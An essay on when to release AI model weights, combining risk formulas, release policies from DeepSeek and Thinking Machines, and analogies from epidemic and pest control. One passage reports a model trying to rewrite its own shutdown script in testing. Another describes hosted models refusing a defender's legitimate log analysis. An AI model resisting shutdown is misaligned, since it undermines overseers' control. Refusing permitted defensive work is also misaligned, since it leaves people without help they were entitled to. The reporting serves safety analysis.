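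Testing screening and containment together can reveal large overlaps in their failures but cannot establish that the rate of joint failure is extremely low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is very low. To be 95 percent confident that two measures fail together less than once in a million cases, testers would need about 3 million independent trials without a joint failure. The trials would also have to resemble real attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

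## Choosing the form and timing of release

A developer can host a model, give it to selected users, publish its weights, or do these one after another. Screening before release has to be more reliable when containment afterward would be less effective.

### How strict the screen must be

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Its developer will tolerate a 0.1 percent chance that the model is dangerous, passes the screen and then does harm that containment fails to stop. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is dangerous, $s$ the sensitivity of the screen, $k$ the chance that containment stops the harm, and $r$ the tolerated residual risk. Then

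$$p(1-s)(1-k) \le r \quad\text{so}\quad s \ge 1 - \frac{r}{p(1-k)}$$

If containment under hosted access stops the harm in 90 percent of cases, the screen needs a sensitivity of 90 percent, which means it may miss one dangerous model in ten. With no containment, which is close to the situation for open weights, it needs a sensitivity of 99 percent and may miss only one in a hundred. The table gives the required sensitivity for other starting values.

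| Harm stopped by containment | 2% chance that the model is dangerous | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 96.7% |
| 99% | No screen needed | No screen needed | 67% |

A screen with 95 percent sensitivity would be good enough to justify hosting the model with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, but not publishing its weights. The higher sensitivity needed for publishing weights is also much harder to verify. To be 95 percent confident that a screen catches at least 90 percent of dangerous models, testers would need to try it on 29 models they knew to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. For 99 percent, they would need about 300 such models.

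Since nobody has 300 such models, a developer who wants to publish weights may do better to lower $p$, the chance that the model is dangerous. Cutting $p$ from 10 to 2 percent lowers the required sensitivity for an open release from 99 to 95 percent. Alibaba and Tencent have announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open releases safer, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report.

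The value of $k$ has to apply to the dangers that the screen misses, which may be harder than average to notice. If containment stops 90 percent of all dangers but only half of those the screen misses, the screen for the hosted model needs a sensitivity of 98 percent, almost as high as for open weights.

Hosting a model before publishing its weights can also help, because monitoring its use serves as a second screen. Suppose the first screen catches 95 percent of dangerous models, and monitoring then catches 90 percent of those it missed. Together they catch 99.5 percent, which leaves a 0.05 percent chance of publishing dangerous weights. The hosted period adds a risk of up to 0.05 percent, so the total just meets the limit. This only works if the hosted period is long enough for problems to appear. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights.

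### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it would make these decisions. The summary reaffirmed its practice of publishing most of its models' weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. But hosted access and open weights would now require separate approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

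DeepSeek would test every candidate for open release without the filters that run on its servers, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. In late November, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the filters and 12 percent with them. Testing only the hosted version would have missed most of these attempts.

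DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek would place each model in one of three tiers for each danger. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model's overall benchmark ranking does not determine its tier. A model could be mediocre on average and still lead in hacking. 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions.

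| Tier | The model's level for a given danger | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the standard assessment. |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek compares the risk with its red lines, applies safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), considers a staged release and obtains its ethics committee's approval. |
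| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The comparison must also show a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines. |

The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee can also invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that a model's evaluators must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This gives some protection against commercial pressure, although both groups still work for DeepSeek.

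The best open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so a new DeepSeek model that was the best open model would usually fall into L2. However, a model's tier can change when other developers publish models. If a careless rival released the weights of a very dangerous model, any slightly weaker DeepSeek model would drop to L1 and avoid the extra conditions. Wallace and colleagues warned that comparisons with existing open models can let the danger rise gradually in this way. 程 reports that DeepSeek also plans to record each model's cumulative contribution to risk. This record might reveal such a trend.

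The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They take into account where people will use a model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. DeepSeek would apply the red lines by expert judgement, without fixed numerical limits. It also did not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for L3 models, so outsiders could not check whether a margin meant a residual risk of 0.1 percent or 5 percent.

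On 4 December, 观察者网 reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and described its contents from copies others had saved. It is unclear why DeepSeek removed it or whether the policy still applies.

### Asking whether defences are ready

Thinking Machines, an American developer led by Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that before a release it asks whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready. It uses "ecosystem" to mean everyone who would have to cope with misuse, such as the organisations that repair software and detect attacks.

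In assessing Inkling, Thinking Machines focused mostly on the model itself. The company ran its own tests, had four outside organisations look for problems, and retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open models. Thinking Machines considers this kind of finding important but insufficient, so it also asked whether Inkling might make an existing capability easier to use, for instance because it handles images and sound as well as text.

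The question about readiness will matter more for stronger models. DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other models can do, whereas Thinking Machines would also consider improvements in society's defences, so a model it holds back today could become safe enough to publish once defenders have prepared. In the formula, better defences raise $k$ even for open weights, because they work against any attacker. But they have to be very good to make much difference. If they stop half of the harm, the required sensitivity falls only from 99 to 98 percent. The study of Australia's resilience found that nobody has defined how much preparation is enough.

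Thinking Machines notes that defenders prepare by working with capable models, but that each increase in access also lets in more potential misusers. It proposes to widen access in stages, through monitored hosting, retraining on its own servers and access for vetted defenders, and at each stage to "choose the most open option the evidence supports". The stages have to move quickly, or defenders will be preparing for models that are already out of date.

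This approach could lead Thinking Machines to keep some models closed. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that the company's later models may not be open, and that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers based on demonstrated safety instead of treating openness as a goal in itself.

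### Whom withholding delays

Holding back a model gives defenders time only if it delays attackers, and it may delay defenders more. Daniel Commey models this problem in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. When a developer restricts a model, sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency or a well-funded criminal group, can look for a substitute by stealing the weights, imitating the model or waiting for a rival's release. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but opportunistic attackers mostly have to wait until a model is easy to get.

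Each group finds a substitute at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance that it has one within $t$ years is

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

and the average wait is $1/\lambda$ years. The rates for separate routes add up, so an attacker who can expect theft to succeed at a rate of 0.2 and a rival's release to arrive at 0.75 has a total rate of 0.95. Commey uses 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. These figures are illustrative.

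Commey gives less weight to later years, at a discount rate $\rho$ of 0.35 per year. Compared with immediate release, a group under restriction still has the capability for this share of the discounted time:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \rho}$$

Withholding reduces attackers' time with the capability by 27 percent and defenders' by 33 percent. Defenders lose more whenever attackers find substitutes faster. Restriction looks much better if defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and attackers at only 0.2. An open release then raises attackers' chance of having the capability after one year by 82 percentage points, and defenders' by only 22.

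Even a technically skilled defender can lose access to AI models when it needs them. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, it wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The hosted models it tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Commey cautions that this single case doesn't show how often safeguards block defenders. Still, the case suggests that emergency teams should have an approved model ready in advance.

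Longer delays for defenders do not by themselves make open release the better policy. It would give opportunistic attackers a capability they could hardly get otherwise, and nobody could take it back. Commey's simplest version of the model combines these costs and benefits into a threshold for the attackers' rate. Open release is better when

$$\lambda > \lambda^* = \rho\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

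Here $\theta$ is the share of the sophisticated attackers' harm that would have to happen anyway for open release to break even. Suppose this harm would total 100 after an immediate release, and the release's other effects, such as better defence and wider access minus opportunistic misuse, are worth a net 40. Release then breaks even if 60 of the 100 would have happened anyway, so $\theta$ is 0.6. The threshold is about 0.53 per year, which means open release is better if attackers would find a substitute in less than about 23 months on average. If the other effects are worth only 20, the threshold rises to 1.4 per year and the average wait must be under about 9 months.

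The threshold doesn't always exist. If the other effects are harmful overall, restriction is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If the other effects are worth more than 100, open release is better even when those attackers have no substitute.

Commey treats the true rates as unmeasured, and the lag between closed and open models is only a rough guide to the attackers' rate. At hacking, a lag of four to seven months would suggest a rate of roughly 1.7 to 3 per year, well above both thresholds in the example, but attackers may need more time to put a model to use, or may get one sooner by theft. Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But the most common kind of substitute is a rival's published weights, which both groups get on the same day. The case for open release depends on attackers having a head start, which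 would then have to come from theft or from attackers' ability to use a new model faster.

The developer may benefit from a form of release that isn't best for the public. Restricted access brings in subscription revenue whether or not it improves security. Open release can win users and undercut a competitor while misuse harms other people.

### Giving defenders the model first

A compromise is to give selected defenders the model for a limited time before the public gets it. This defender-first window succeeds only if the defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy protection at an average rate of $\mu$ per year and the window lasts $\tau$ years, the chance of success in Commey's model is

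$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that defenders win if the race has no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that one side finishes before the window closes. With $\mu$ at 2.5 and $\lambda$ at 0.95, a one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time. With slow defenders and fast attackers, at $\mu$ = 0.5 and $\lambda$ = 4, it succeeds 11 percent of the time. The table adds a middle case in which attackers take five months on average, similar to the recent lag of open models.

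| Length of window | $\mu$ = 2.5, $\lambda$ = 0.95 | $\mu$ = 2.5, $\lambda$ = 2.4 | $\mu$ = 0.5, $\lambda$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 36% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 47% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 51% | 11% |
| No end | 72% | 51% | 11% |

Extending the window beyond six months barely helps when attackers are fast. Doubling the defenders' speed helps much more. In the worst case, raising $\mu$ from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of success with a one-year window from 11 to 20 percent. The formula describes one typical deployment, so even a high chance would leave many organisations unprotected. It also assumes that the protection works and that none of the selected defenders leaks the model.

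Commey then compared four policies in a fuller model where a large gap between attackers' and defenders' abilities does disproportionate harm. With the illustrative starting values, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediately publishing weights with safeguards. That length is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so it isn't a recommendation.

Commey tested how much the result depended on those values by varying 13 of them across 2,048 combinations, then repeated the test with wider ranges. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy was best.

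| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Restricted access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to try, not probabilities that a policy is right. With narrower ranges, restricted access was best in only 7.7 percent of combinations, less than a quarter of its share with the wider ranges. Many results were also close. The defender-first window was best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of those its margin was too small to mean much.

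Opportunistic misuse affected the ranking more than the speed of sophisticated attackers did. Restricted access was best in 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it was in the highest. Its share changed less with the speed of sophisticated attackers, falling from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 percent in the fastest. A developer who argues for open release because "the serious attackers will get it anyway" is therefore overlooking opportunistic misusers, who may matter more.

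Releasing weights with safeguards did well in the model, even though sophisticated attackers in the model can remove the safeguards. The safeguards still deter some casual misusers, but they also hinder defenders. They are worth having when they prevent more harm by deterring misuse than they cause by obstructing defensive work.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something close to a defender-first window with Project Glasswing, its preview of Mythos for about 150 organisations. Mythos's weights were never published, but the window ended about five months later, when an open-weight model became about as good at building attacks.

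Mythos found flaws much faster than people could deal with them. In an early review of Anthropic's public ledger, the security firm VulnCheck noted that only 1,596 of 23,019 possible flaws had reached the maintainers of the affected software. Anthropic's figures for 22 May, which Openwall (2026) quotes, show that those reports went to 281 open-source projects. To Anthropic's knowledge, maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concluded in June that AI was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could patch them.

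By November the backlog had grown. The firm later counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If the counts are comparable, reports had more than tripled since May while fixes had only a little more than doubled, so the share fixed fell from 6 to 4 percent.

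Anthropic had already given part of its answer in May, when it explained that people independently check each flaw before anyone reports it, and that this checking was the slowest step. It also noted that maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing a notice, so some repairs may be missing from the ledger. The need for checking explains well why so few of the 23,019 possible flaws, some of which may have been false alarms, had reached maintainers. It doesn't explain why maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws they received. As Anthropic sent out more reports, the main delay seems to have moved from its reviewers to the maintainers, many of whom may never have had access to Mythos.

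The counts allow a rough estimate of $\mu$, the repair rate. Between May and November, maintainers made about 120 recorded fixes, while the number of reported but unfixed flaws averaged about 3,200. That gives roughly 0.075 per year, compared with 2.5 in Commey's starting values. With the attackers' rate at 0.95, a one-year window would then have about a 5 percent chance of protecting against a given flaw, instead of 70 percent. If maintainers had worked ten times as fast as the ledger's counts imply, the chance would be about 36 percent.

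This estimate probably understates what the project achieved overall. It counts all flaws equally, although maintainers may have repaired the most dangerous ones first, and it omits repairs that participating companies made to their own private software. It also overstates the protection from each fix, because not all users install it. Public credits for finding flaws are an even less complete measure. Early in the project, VulnCheck searched published vulnerability records and found 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that explicitly named Glasswing.

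Results from another programme suggest that the repair rate can be higher. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs that it reported to open-source projects. The projects have accepted fixes for 466, or 23 percent, and haven't yet decided on fixes for another 213. Trail of Bits often includes a proposed repair in its reports, which may save maintainers work. It also covers 70 projects, a quarter as many as Anthropic's reports had reached by May, and the flaws it reports may be easier to fix, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

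The US government is also trying to speed up repairs. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI, decides which are most urgent, and passes them to the people who defend government systems and essential infrastructure. The announcement included no figures for how much faster this would make repairs.

Commey recommends ending a defender-first window when defenders have achieved results, such as tested patches and protected systems, because a fixed date may arrive with most of the work undone. Commey also recommends helping organisations that could not otherwise install the patches. But attackers may find a substitute before defenders finish, so Commey would have developers reconsider a release decision whenever a comparable foreign model appears, running one becomes much cheaper, people remove a model's safeguards, or defenders fail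 to make the repairs they promised.

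## Evidence from epidemics, gene synthesis and invasive species

Governments have long tried to keep diseases and pests out and to control those that get in. Entry controls correspond roughly to screening AI before release, and local control to containment after release. Experience with these measures can therefore test some of the reasoning about AI, although AI differs in ways that matter.

### Travel limits and slower transmission

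In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) simulated the early spread of COVID-19. Their model divided the world into more than 3,200 areas and used flight and ground travel data to estimate how often infected people would carry the virus from one area to another. Fitting the model to cases detected outside China gave a reproduction number of about 2.6 and a doubling time of 4.2 days.

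In the simulation, closing Wuhan to travel on 23 January 2020 delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only about three days, because the virus had already reached other cities. The closure helped other countries more at first, reducing their imported cases by 77 percent in early February. But imported cases began rising again within weeks, as Shanghai, Beijing and other cities replaced Wuhan as the main sources. Restricting a single AI model could similarly lose its effect once rivals release equivalent models.

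The researchers then modelled cuts of 40 or 90 percent in travel to and from mainland China, and combined each cut with a reduction in transmission of 0, 25 or 50 percent. Transmission could fall because cases were isolated early or because people changed their behaviour. The table gives the number of imported cases per day in other countries on 1 March.

| Cut in transmission | Imports with 40% less travel | Imports with 90% less travel | Epidemic in mainland China |
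|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 35 | The peak comes at most two weeks late. |
| 25% | 26 | 5 | The peak moves from late April or early May to late June. |
| 50% | Under 10 | Under 10 | Daily new infections never exceed 1 per 1,000 people. |

Chinazzi and colleagues describe the combination of tighter travel limits and slower transmission as having a "much larger synergistic effect". In the import figures, however, the combined effect is not larger than the sum of the separate effects, which is a stricter test of synergy. Starting from 170 cases a day, tighter travel limits alone prevent 135 and slower transmission alone prevents 144, a total of 279, while both together prevent 165. Two measures acting independently would also leave 5 cases a day, since tighter travel limits alone leave about 21 percent of cases and slower transmission alone leaves about 15 percent.

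Measured as delay, however, travel cuts and slower transmission can reinforce each other. Cutting travel by 90 percent leaves a tenth as many infected arrivals, and it takes about 3.3 doublings to make up the difference. At 4.2 days per doubling, that is a delay of 14 days, in line with the simulation. If slower transmission stretched the doubling time to 8.4 days, the same travel cut would produce a delay of 28 days.

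Suppose a country would reach a dangerous number of infections after ten doublings, or 42 days. The travel cut alone would delay this by 14 days and slower transmission alone by 42, but together they would delay it by 70 days, 14 more than the sum.

The simulation relied on early data and assumed that travel restrictions would last until the end of June, which Chinazzi and colleagues thought might not be feasible.

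### How certain the evidence on borders is

*Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Grépin, Aston and Burns, 2023) combined five systematic reviews covering 135 studies. Checking travellers for symptoms did little. Laboratory tests worked better, but testing alone would probably find no more than about half of infected travellers. Quarantine was the most effective single measure, especially with testing, although most of the evidence came from stays of about 14 days.

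Travel restrictions seem to have worked mainly at the start of an outbreak, when most cases came from a few places. When the Omicron variant appeared, the UK restricted travellers from southern Africa, but many strains had already arrived. The United States, whose travellers faced no such restrictions, soon became an important source of further strains.

These conclusions rest on weak evidence. Only 43 of the 135 studies used observations, and the rest used models. In one review, estimates of how much travel restrictions reduced cases ranged from 1.8 to 97.8 percent. The same review rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for every outcome but one. Most countries adopted several measures at once, and few studies separated their effects.

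The evidence is especially thin for places that combined strict border controls with strict domestic measures. The reviews looked for studies of specific border measures, so they largely left out the combined systems that kept New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong nearly free of the virus for long periods. Grépin and colleagues conclude that border controls were important in such places, but only alongside strong domestic measures.

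### What got past New Zealand's border

New Zealand first eliminated SARS-CoV-2 in May 2020. After that, nearly everyone who entered the country had to spend 14 days in a government-run quarantine hotel, with tests on days 0, 3 and 12. Douglas, Geoghegan and colleagues (2021), in *Real-Time Genomics for Tracking Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Border Incursions*, traced the infections that got past these controls. By the end of April 2021, some 135,000 people had returned, and the country had contained all 13 of the resulting outbreaks, which totaled 225 community cases and 3 deaths.

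Seven of the outbreaks began in quarantine hotels, three with airline or airport workers and one on a cargo ship. These 11 outbreaks had 31 community cases between them. The other two had 194 cases, and investigators never found their source. Only those two led to stay-at-home orders, both in Auckland.

Information from the border system could also make the local response faster and less disruptive. Laboratories regularly sequenced the virus from infected people in quarantine, so when a case appeared in the community, investigators could look for a match, usually within 12 hours of the positive test. In November 2020, a shop worker in central Auckland tested positive with no known contact with another case. Sequencing linked the infection to a member of the defence force who had caught the virus while working at a quarantine facility. Officials asked people to avoid the city centre for about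 three days but did not raise the alert level.

Even a good entry control missed some cases. Steyn, Plank and colleagues (2021) modelled the quarantine system in *Managing the risk of a COVID-19 outbreak from border arrivals*. They assumed that a test finds very few infections in the first three days and that detection peaks around the eighth day, at about 80 percent of symptomatic infections. They found that 14 days with two tests was highly effective, provided people did not infect each other inside the hotels. Such infections did sometimes occur, and *Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 during Border Quarantine and Air Travel* describes the investigation of one, in a traveller who fell ill in the community after 14 days of quarantine and two negative tests.

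Steyn and colleagues also explain that how strict border controls need to be depends on conditions inside the country. Where the virus is already common, stopping 95 percent of imported cases is a good result, because the remaining 5 percent add little. In a country without the virus, any one of those remaining cases could start an epidemic, so the country needs both stricter border controls and a plan for tracing and isolating the cases that get through. Taiwan, Iceland and Vietnam also kept cases very low with a mixture of border controls and domestic restrictions.

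Nobody knows what would have happened in New Zealand with only one of the measures, so its record doesn't prove that the combination did more than the sum of its parts. The combination also didn't always work. The Australian state of Victoria quarantined arrivals too, but it had a major outbreak in July 2020 that probably began in a quarantine facility. When the Delta variant reached New Zealand in August 2021, only 38 percent of eligible people had received a first vaccine dose. According to *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework and the transition away from the elimination strategy*, the country responded quickly and effectively but could not eliminate the outbreak. Delta spread more easily than earlier variants, so measures that had once stopped transmission may no longer have been enough.

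A hosted AI model is the closest parallel to New Zealand's border, because the host controls access and keeps records. With open weights, no one can do this for every user. Most infected travellers also had good reason to cooperate with doctors, whereas someone planning an attack will try to hide. Finally, an epidemic slows as people become immune, but software becomes safer only if someone repairs it.

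### Orders for synthetic DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. Many compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. If an order raises concerns, staff ask questions and may refuse it. This screening is an entry control for pathogens, and it also serves as part of containment when an AI model has already helped someone plan an attack.

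Checks on DNA orders have several gaps. They are voluntary in many countries, each company sees only its own orders, and some laboratories can make DNA on their own machines. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and the biologist Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders for disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. A US framework from the same year required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, and did not cover purchases made with private money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

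Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) explains how such checks could fit into a wider defence against engineered pandemics. Delay means limiting how many people can obtain a pandemic virus, by screening all DNA orders and discouraging research that identifies new ones. Detect means sequencing genetic material from sources such as sewage and airports to find any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. Defend means having protective equipment ready for essential workers and using ultraviolet light to make indoor air safer, so that society can keep running until a vaccine exists.

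Detection and defence depend heavily on each other. A warning saves few people if there is no equipment to hand out, and stored equipment does little good until someone knows to use it. Delay mainly provides time to build detection and defence. Entry control can fail against new threats because a supplier's software can miss a sequence that resembles nothing on its list. Outbreak detection would share this weakness if it searched only for known threats, but it can look for growth instead, since a new virus that spreads widely will still leave a growing trace in sewage.

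Nobody has tested the whole plan against a deliberate pandemic. Its entry control also has an advantage that controls on AI lack, because DNA is a physical product that someone has to make, while an AI model's weights can reach a new user without passing through a supplier. But an attacker who uses AI to design a virus still needs the DNA.

### One island, one budget

Ecologists have studied how to divide a budget between keeping a pest out and finding it early. *Protecting islands from pest invasion* (Moore, Rout and colleagues, 2010) models an island without a particular pest. Its managers can pay for quarantine, which makes an arrival less likely, or for surveillance, which finds the pest while eradication is still cheap. The best plan minimises the total cost of management and damage.

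The best plans rarely funded both quarantine and surveillance. Quarantine was the better choice if it was more cost-effective, if even a small invasion was very costly, or if the pest was hard to eradicate. Surveillance was better if it was considerably more cost-effective and early detection saved a great deal. *Allocating biosecurity resources between preventing, detecting, and eradicating island invasions* (Rout, Moore and colleagues, 2011) added spending on eradication and found that giving up is sometimes cheapest once a pest is widespread.

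Both groups used black rats on Barrow Island, a nature reserve off Western Australia with a large gas plant, as an example. Results from the 2010 model favoured surveillance, but the island's managers were spending heavily on quarantine. Moore and colleagues suggested that this was because managers tend to avoid risk and environmental losses are hard to price.

*Keeping Australia's islands free of introduced rodents* (2013) defends using both quarantine and surveillance on Barrow Island, because together they had so far kept black rats from establishing there, and because people had eradicated rats only from relatively small islands, mostly ones without native mammals that the work might harm. In a separate reply to critics, Moore and colleagues explained that they had used the island to illustrate the method, not to recommend how to spend its budget.

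Part of this disagreement is about how to measure harm. The island models minimise average cost. The 2013 article cites an estimated 4 percent risk that rats would become widespread, which could mean the permanent loss of species found nowhere else. If the size of that loss is fixed, the average loss across the worst 1 percent of outcomes (the expected shortfall) doesn't improve until the risk falls below 1 percent, which may take both measures.

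### Reinforcing effects and split budgets

Whether and how to split a budget between two measures depends on what the next unit of money would achieve if spent on each. This is a separate question from whether the measures reinforce each other, which depends on how much harm remains with neither measure, with each alone and with both.

Bonneau, Mandonnet and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated disease management, optimal effort allocation between prevention and control*, show how one measure can deserve the whole budget even when both work. They studied farm diseases, with parasitic worms in goats as their main example. The expected cost is

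$$V = p_m p_f\, e^{-\lambda_p x_p - \lambda_c x_c} + x_p + p_m x_c$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability that the disease occurs and $p_f$ is the loss if it does. The farmer spends $x_p$ on prevention in every case and $x_c$ on control only if the disease occurs. The efficacies $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_c$ measure how quickly each type of spending reduces the loss.

The effects multiply, as they do for independent measures. But each expected euro lowers the exponent by $\lambda_p$ if it goes to prevention and by $\lambda_c/p_m$ if it goes to control, no matter how much has already been spent. The whole budget should therefore go to the measure with the larger reduction per expected euro. A split does as well only if the two reductions are equal.

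Suppose a disease has a 20 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000 euros, so the expected loss is 200 euros. If $\lambda_p$ is 0.02 and $\lambda_c$ is 0.008, an expected euro is twice as effective when spent on control as on prevention. The table compares three ways of spending an expected 52 euros.

| Use of the budget | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|
| All on prevention | 71 |
| Half on each | 42 |
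| All on control | 25 |

This result assumes that each halving of the loss costs as much as the one before. If cheap improvements run out, splitting the budget between the two measures can be better. Suppose the first 10 units of spending on either measure halve the harm, and the next 10 remove only a tenth of what is left. Spending 20 units on one measure leaves 45 percent of the harm, while spending 10 on each leaves 25 percent. The measures still overlap, because each alone removes 50 percent of the harm but together they remove only 75 percent. Two measures can also achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects and still be worse than concentrating on one, as with the two similar drugs, whose joint effect fell short of a double dose of either.

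*Budgeting and portfolio allocation for biosecurity measures* (Kompas, Chu and colleagues, 2019) extended the island model to four threats to Australia. The table gives the best annual spending in millions of Australian dollars, at 2012 prices.

| Threat | Average time between arrivals without extra prevention | Prevention | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange hawkweed, a weed | 5 years | 0 | 1.5 |
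| Foot-and-mouth disease | 50 years | 15.1 | 0 |
| Red imported fire ants | 4.5 years | 0 | 8.3 |
| Papaya fruit fly | 2.25 years | 0.8 | 1.9 |

Only the fruit fly justified spending on measures both before and after arrival. It lives permanently in nearby Papua New Guinea, arrives often and can spread from one farm to about 2,000 in a year. Barriers in the Torres Strait make arrivals rarer, and traps catch the flies that get through.

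Foot-and-mouth disease is the opposite case. An outbreak would cost Australia about 5.7 billion dollars in lost trade, largely regardless of how early anyone noticed it. Farmers would normally detect the disease after about 23 days. Testing milk could shorten this to 19, but there is nothing to find for the first 14. Extra surveillance would therefore gain little. The model assumes that farmers and vets keep reporting sick animals, so the zero in the table doesn't mean that Australia could do without local detection.

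### Before and after discovery

Spending can also shift between prevention and control over time. Kim, Lubowski and colleagues (2006), in *Prevention or Control*, modelled a government that can try to exclude a pest at any time but can control it only after discovering it. They found that, up to a threshold, the government should spend more on exclusion before discovery than on measures afterwards, because delaying discovery avoids both the damage and the later cost of control. If exclusion is too expensive, the government should wait and spend everything on control.

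After a pest is discovered, exclusion still helps by stopping further arrivals, but it competes with control for money. In the model, exclusion becomes cheaper at the margin as the pest population grows, so it should receive more of the budget until the population reaches a critical size. Above that size, all spending should go to control.

Kim and colleagues contrast this with the habit of spending more once an outbreak has begun. US emergency programmes against new pests cost an average of $10.4 million a year in 1991–1995 and $298 million in 2002–2004. However, their model assumes a fixed delay between a pest's arrival and its discovery, so it can't show whether looking harder for the pest would be a better use of money.

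In *Strategic planning of prevention and surveillance for emerging diseases and invasive species*, Wang, Hanley and colleagues (2025) modeled how to divide a budget between prevention and surveillance before a disease is detected. They applied the model to chronic wasting disease, a fatal disease of deer, in New York State. The test simulated outbreaks across all 62 of the state's counties over ten years, with a budget of $500,000 (Smith School of Business, *The business of saving species*, 2025). Compared with current practice, their best plan reduced cases before first detection by an average of 22 percent and detected the disease more than 8 months earlier.

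These gains come from better decisions about where, when and how to spend. The comparison was with the state's existing strategy, not with prevention or surveillance alone, so it doesn't show how much each adds to the other. After some adjustment at the start, the best plan kept both efforts steady for most of the period. For AI, a similar approach would mean continuing to look for misuse during quiet periods instead of waiting for an incident.

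### When delay crosses a threshold

Some species die out when too few individuals are present, for example because they can't find mates. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. Boucekkine, Ruan and Sahlin (2026), in *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management*, included it in a model of a species that can spread between two regions. Without migration or human action, the population $x$ in a region grows at the rate

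$$f(x) = r x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)\frac{x - A}{K}$$

where $r$ sets the speed of growth, $K$ is the largest population the region can support and $A$ is the survival threshold. Below $A$ the population shrinks by itself, and above $A$ it grows towards $K$.

Control raises the threshold below which an invasion dies out. If $K$ is 1,000, $A$ is 100 and $r$ is 4 per year, removing animals at a per-capita rate of 0.4 per year raises it from 100 to about 230. An invasion of 200 animals would then die out instead of growing. If the authorities wait until there are 300, the same effort only limits the population to about 870. Prevention and control can therefore reinforce each other here, since prevention keeps the population small enough for control to eliminate it.

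Boucekkine and colleagues apply this to the European Union, which requires strong evidence of harm before it lists a species for joint action. While the EU waits for that evidence, a population could grow too large to eradicate. In their simulations, two regions that cooperated could eradicate larger starting populations than two that each considered only their own costs. Preventing all spread between regions was generally not worthwhile, but this result partly reflects their assumption that the cost of prevention rises without limit.

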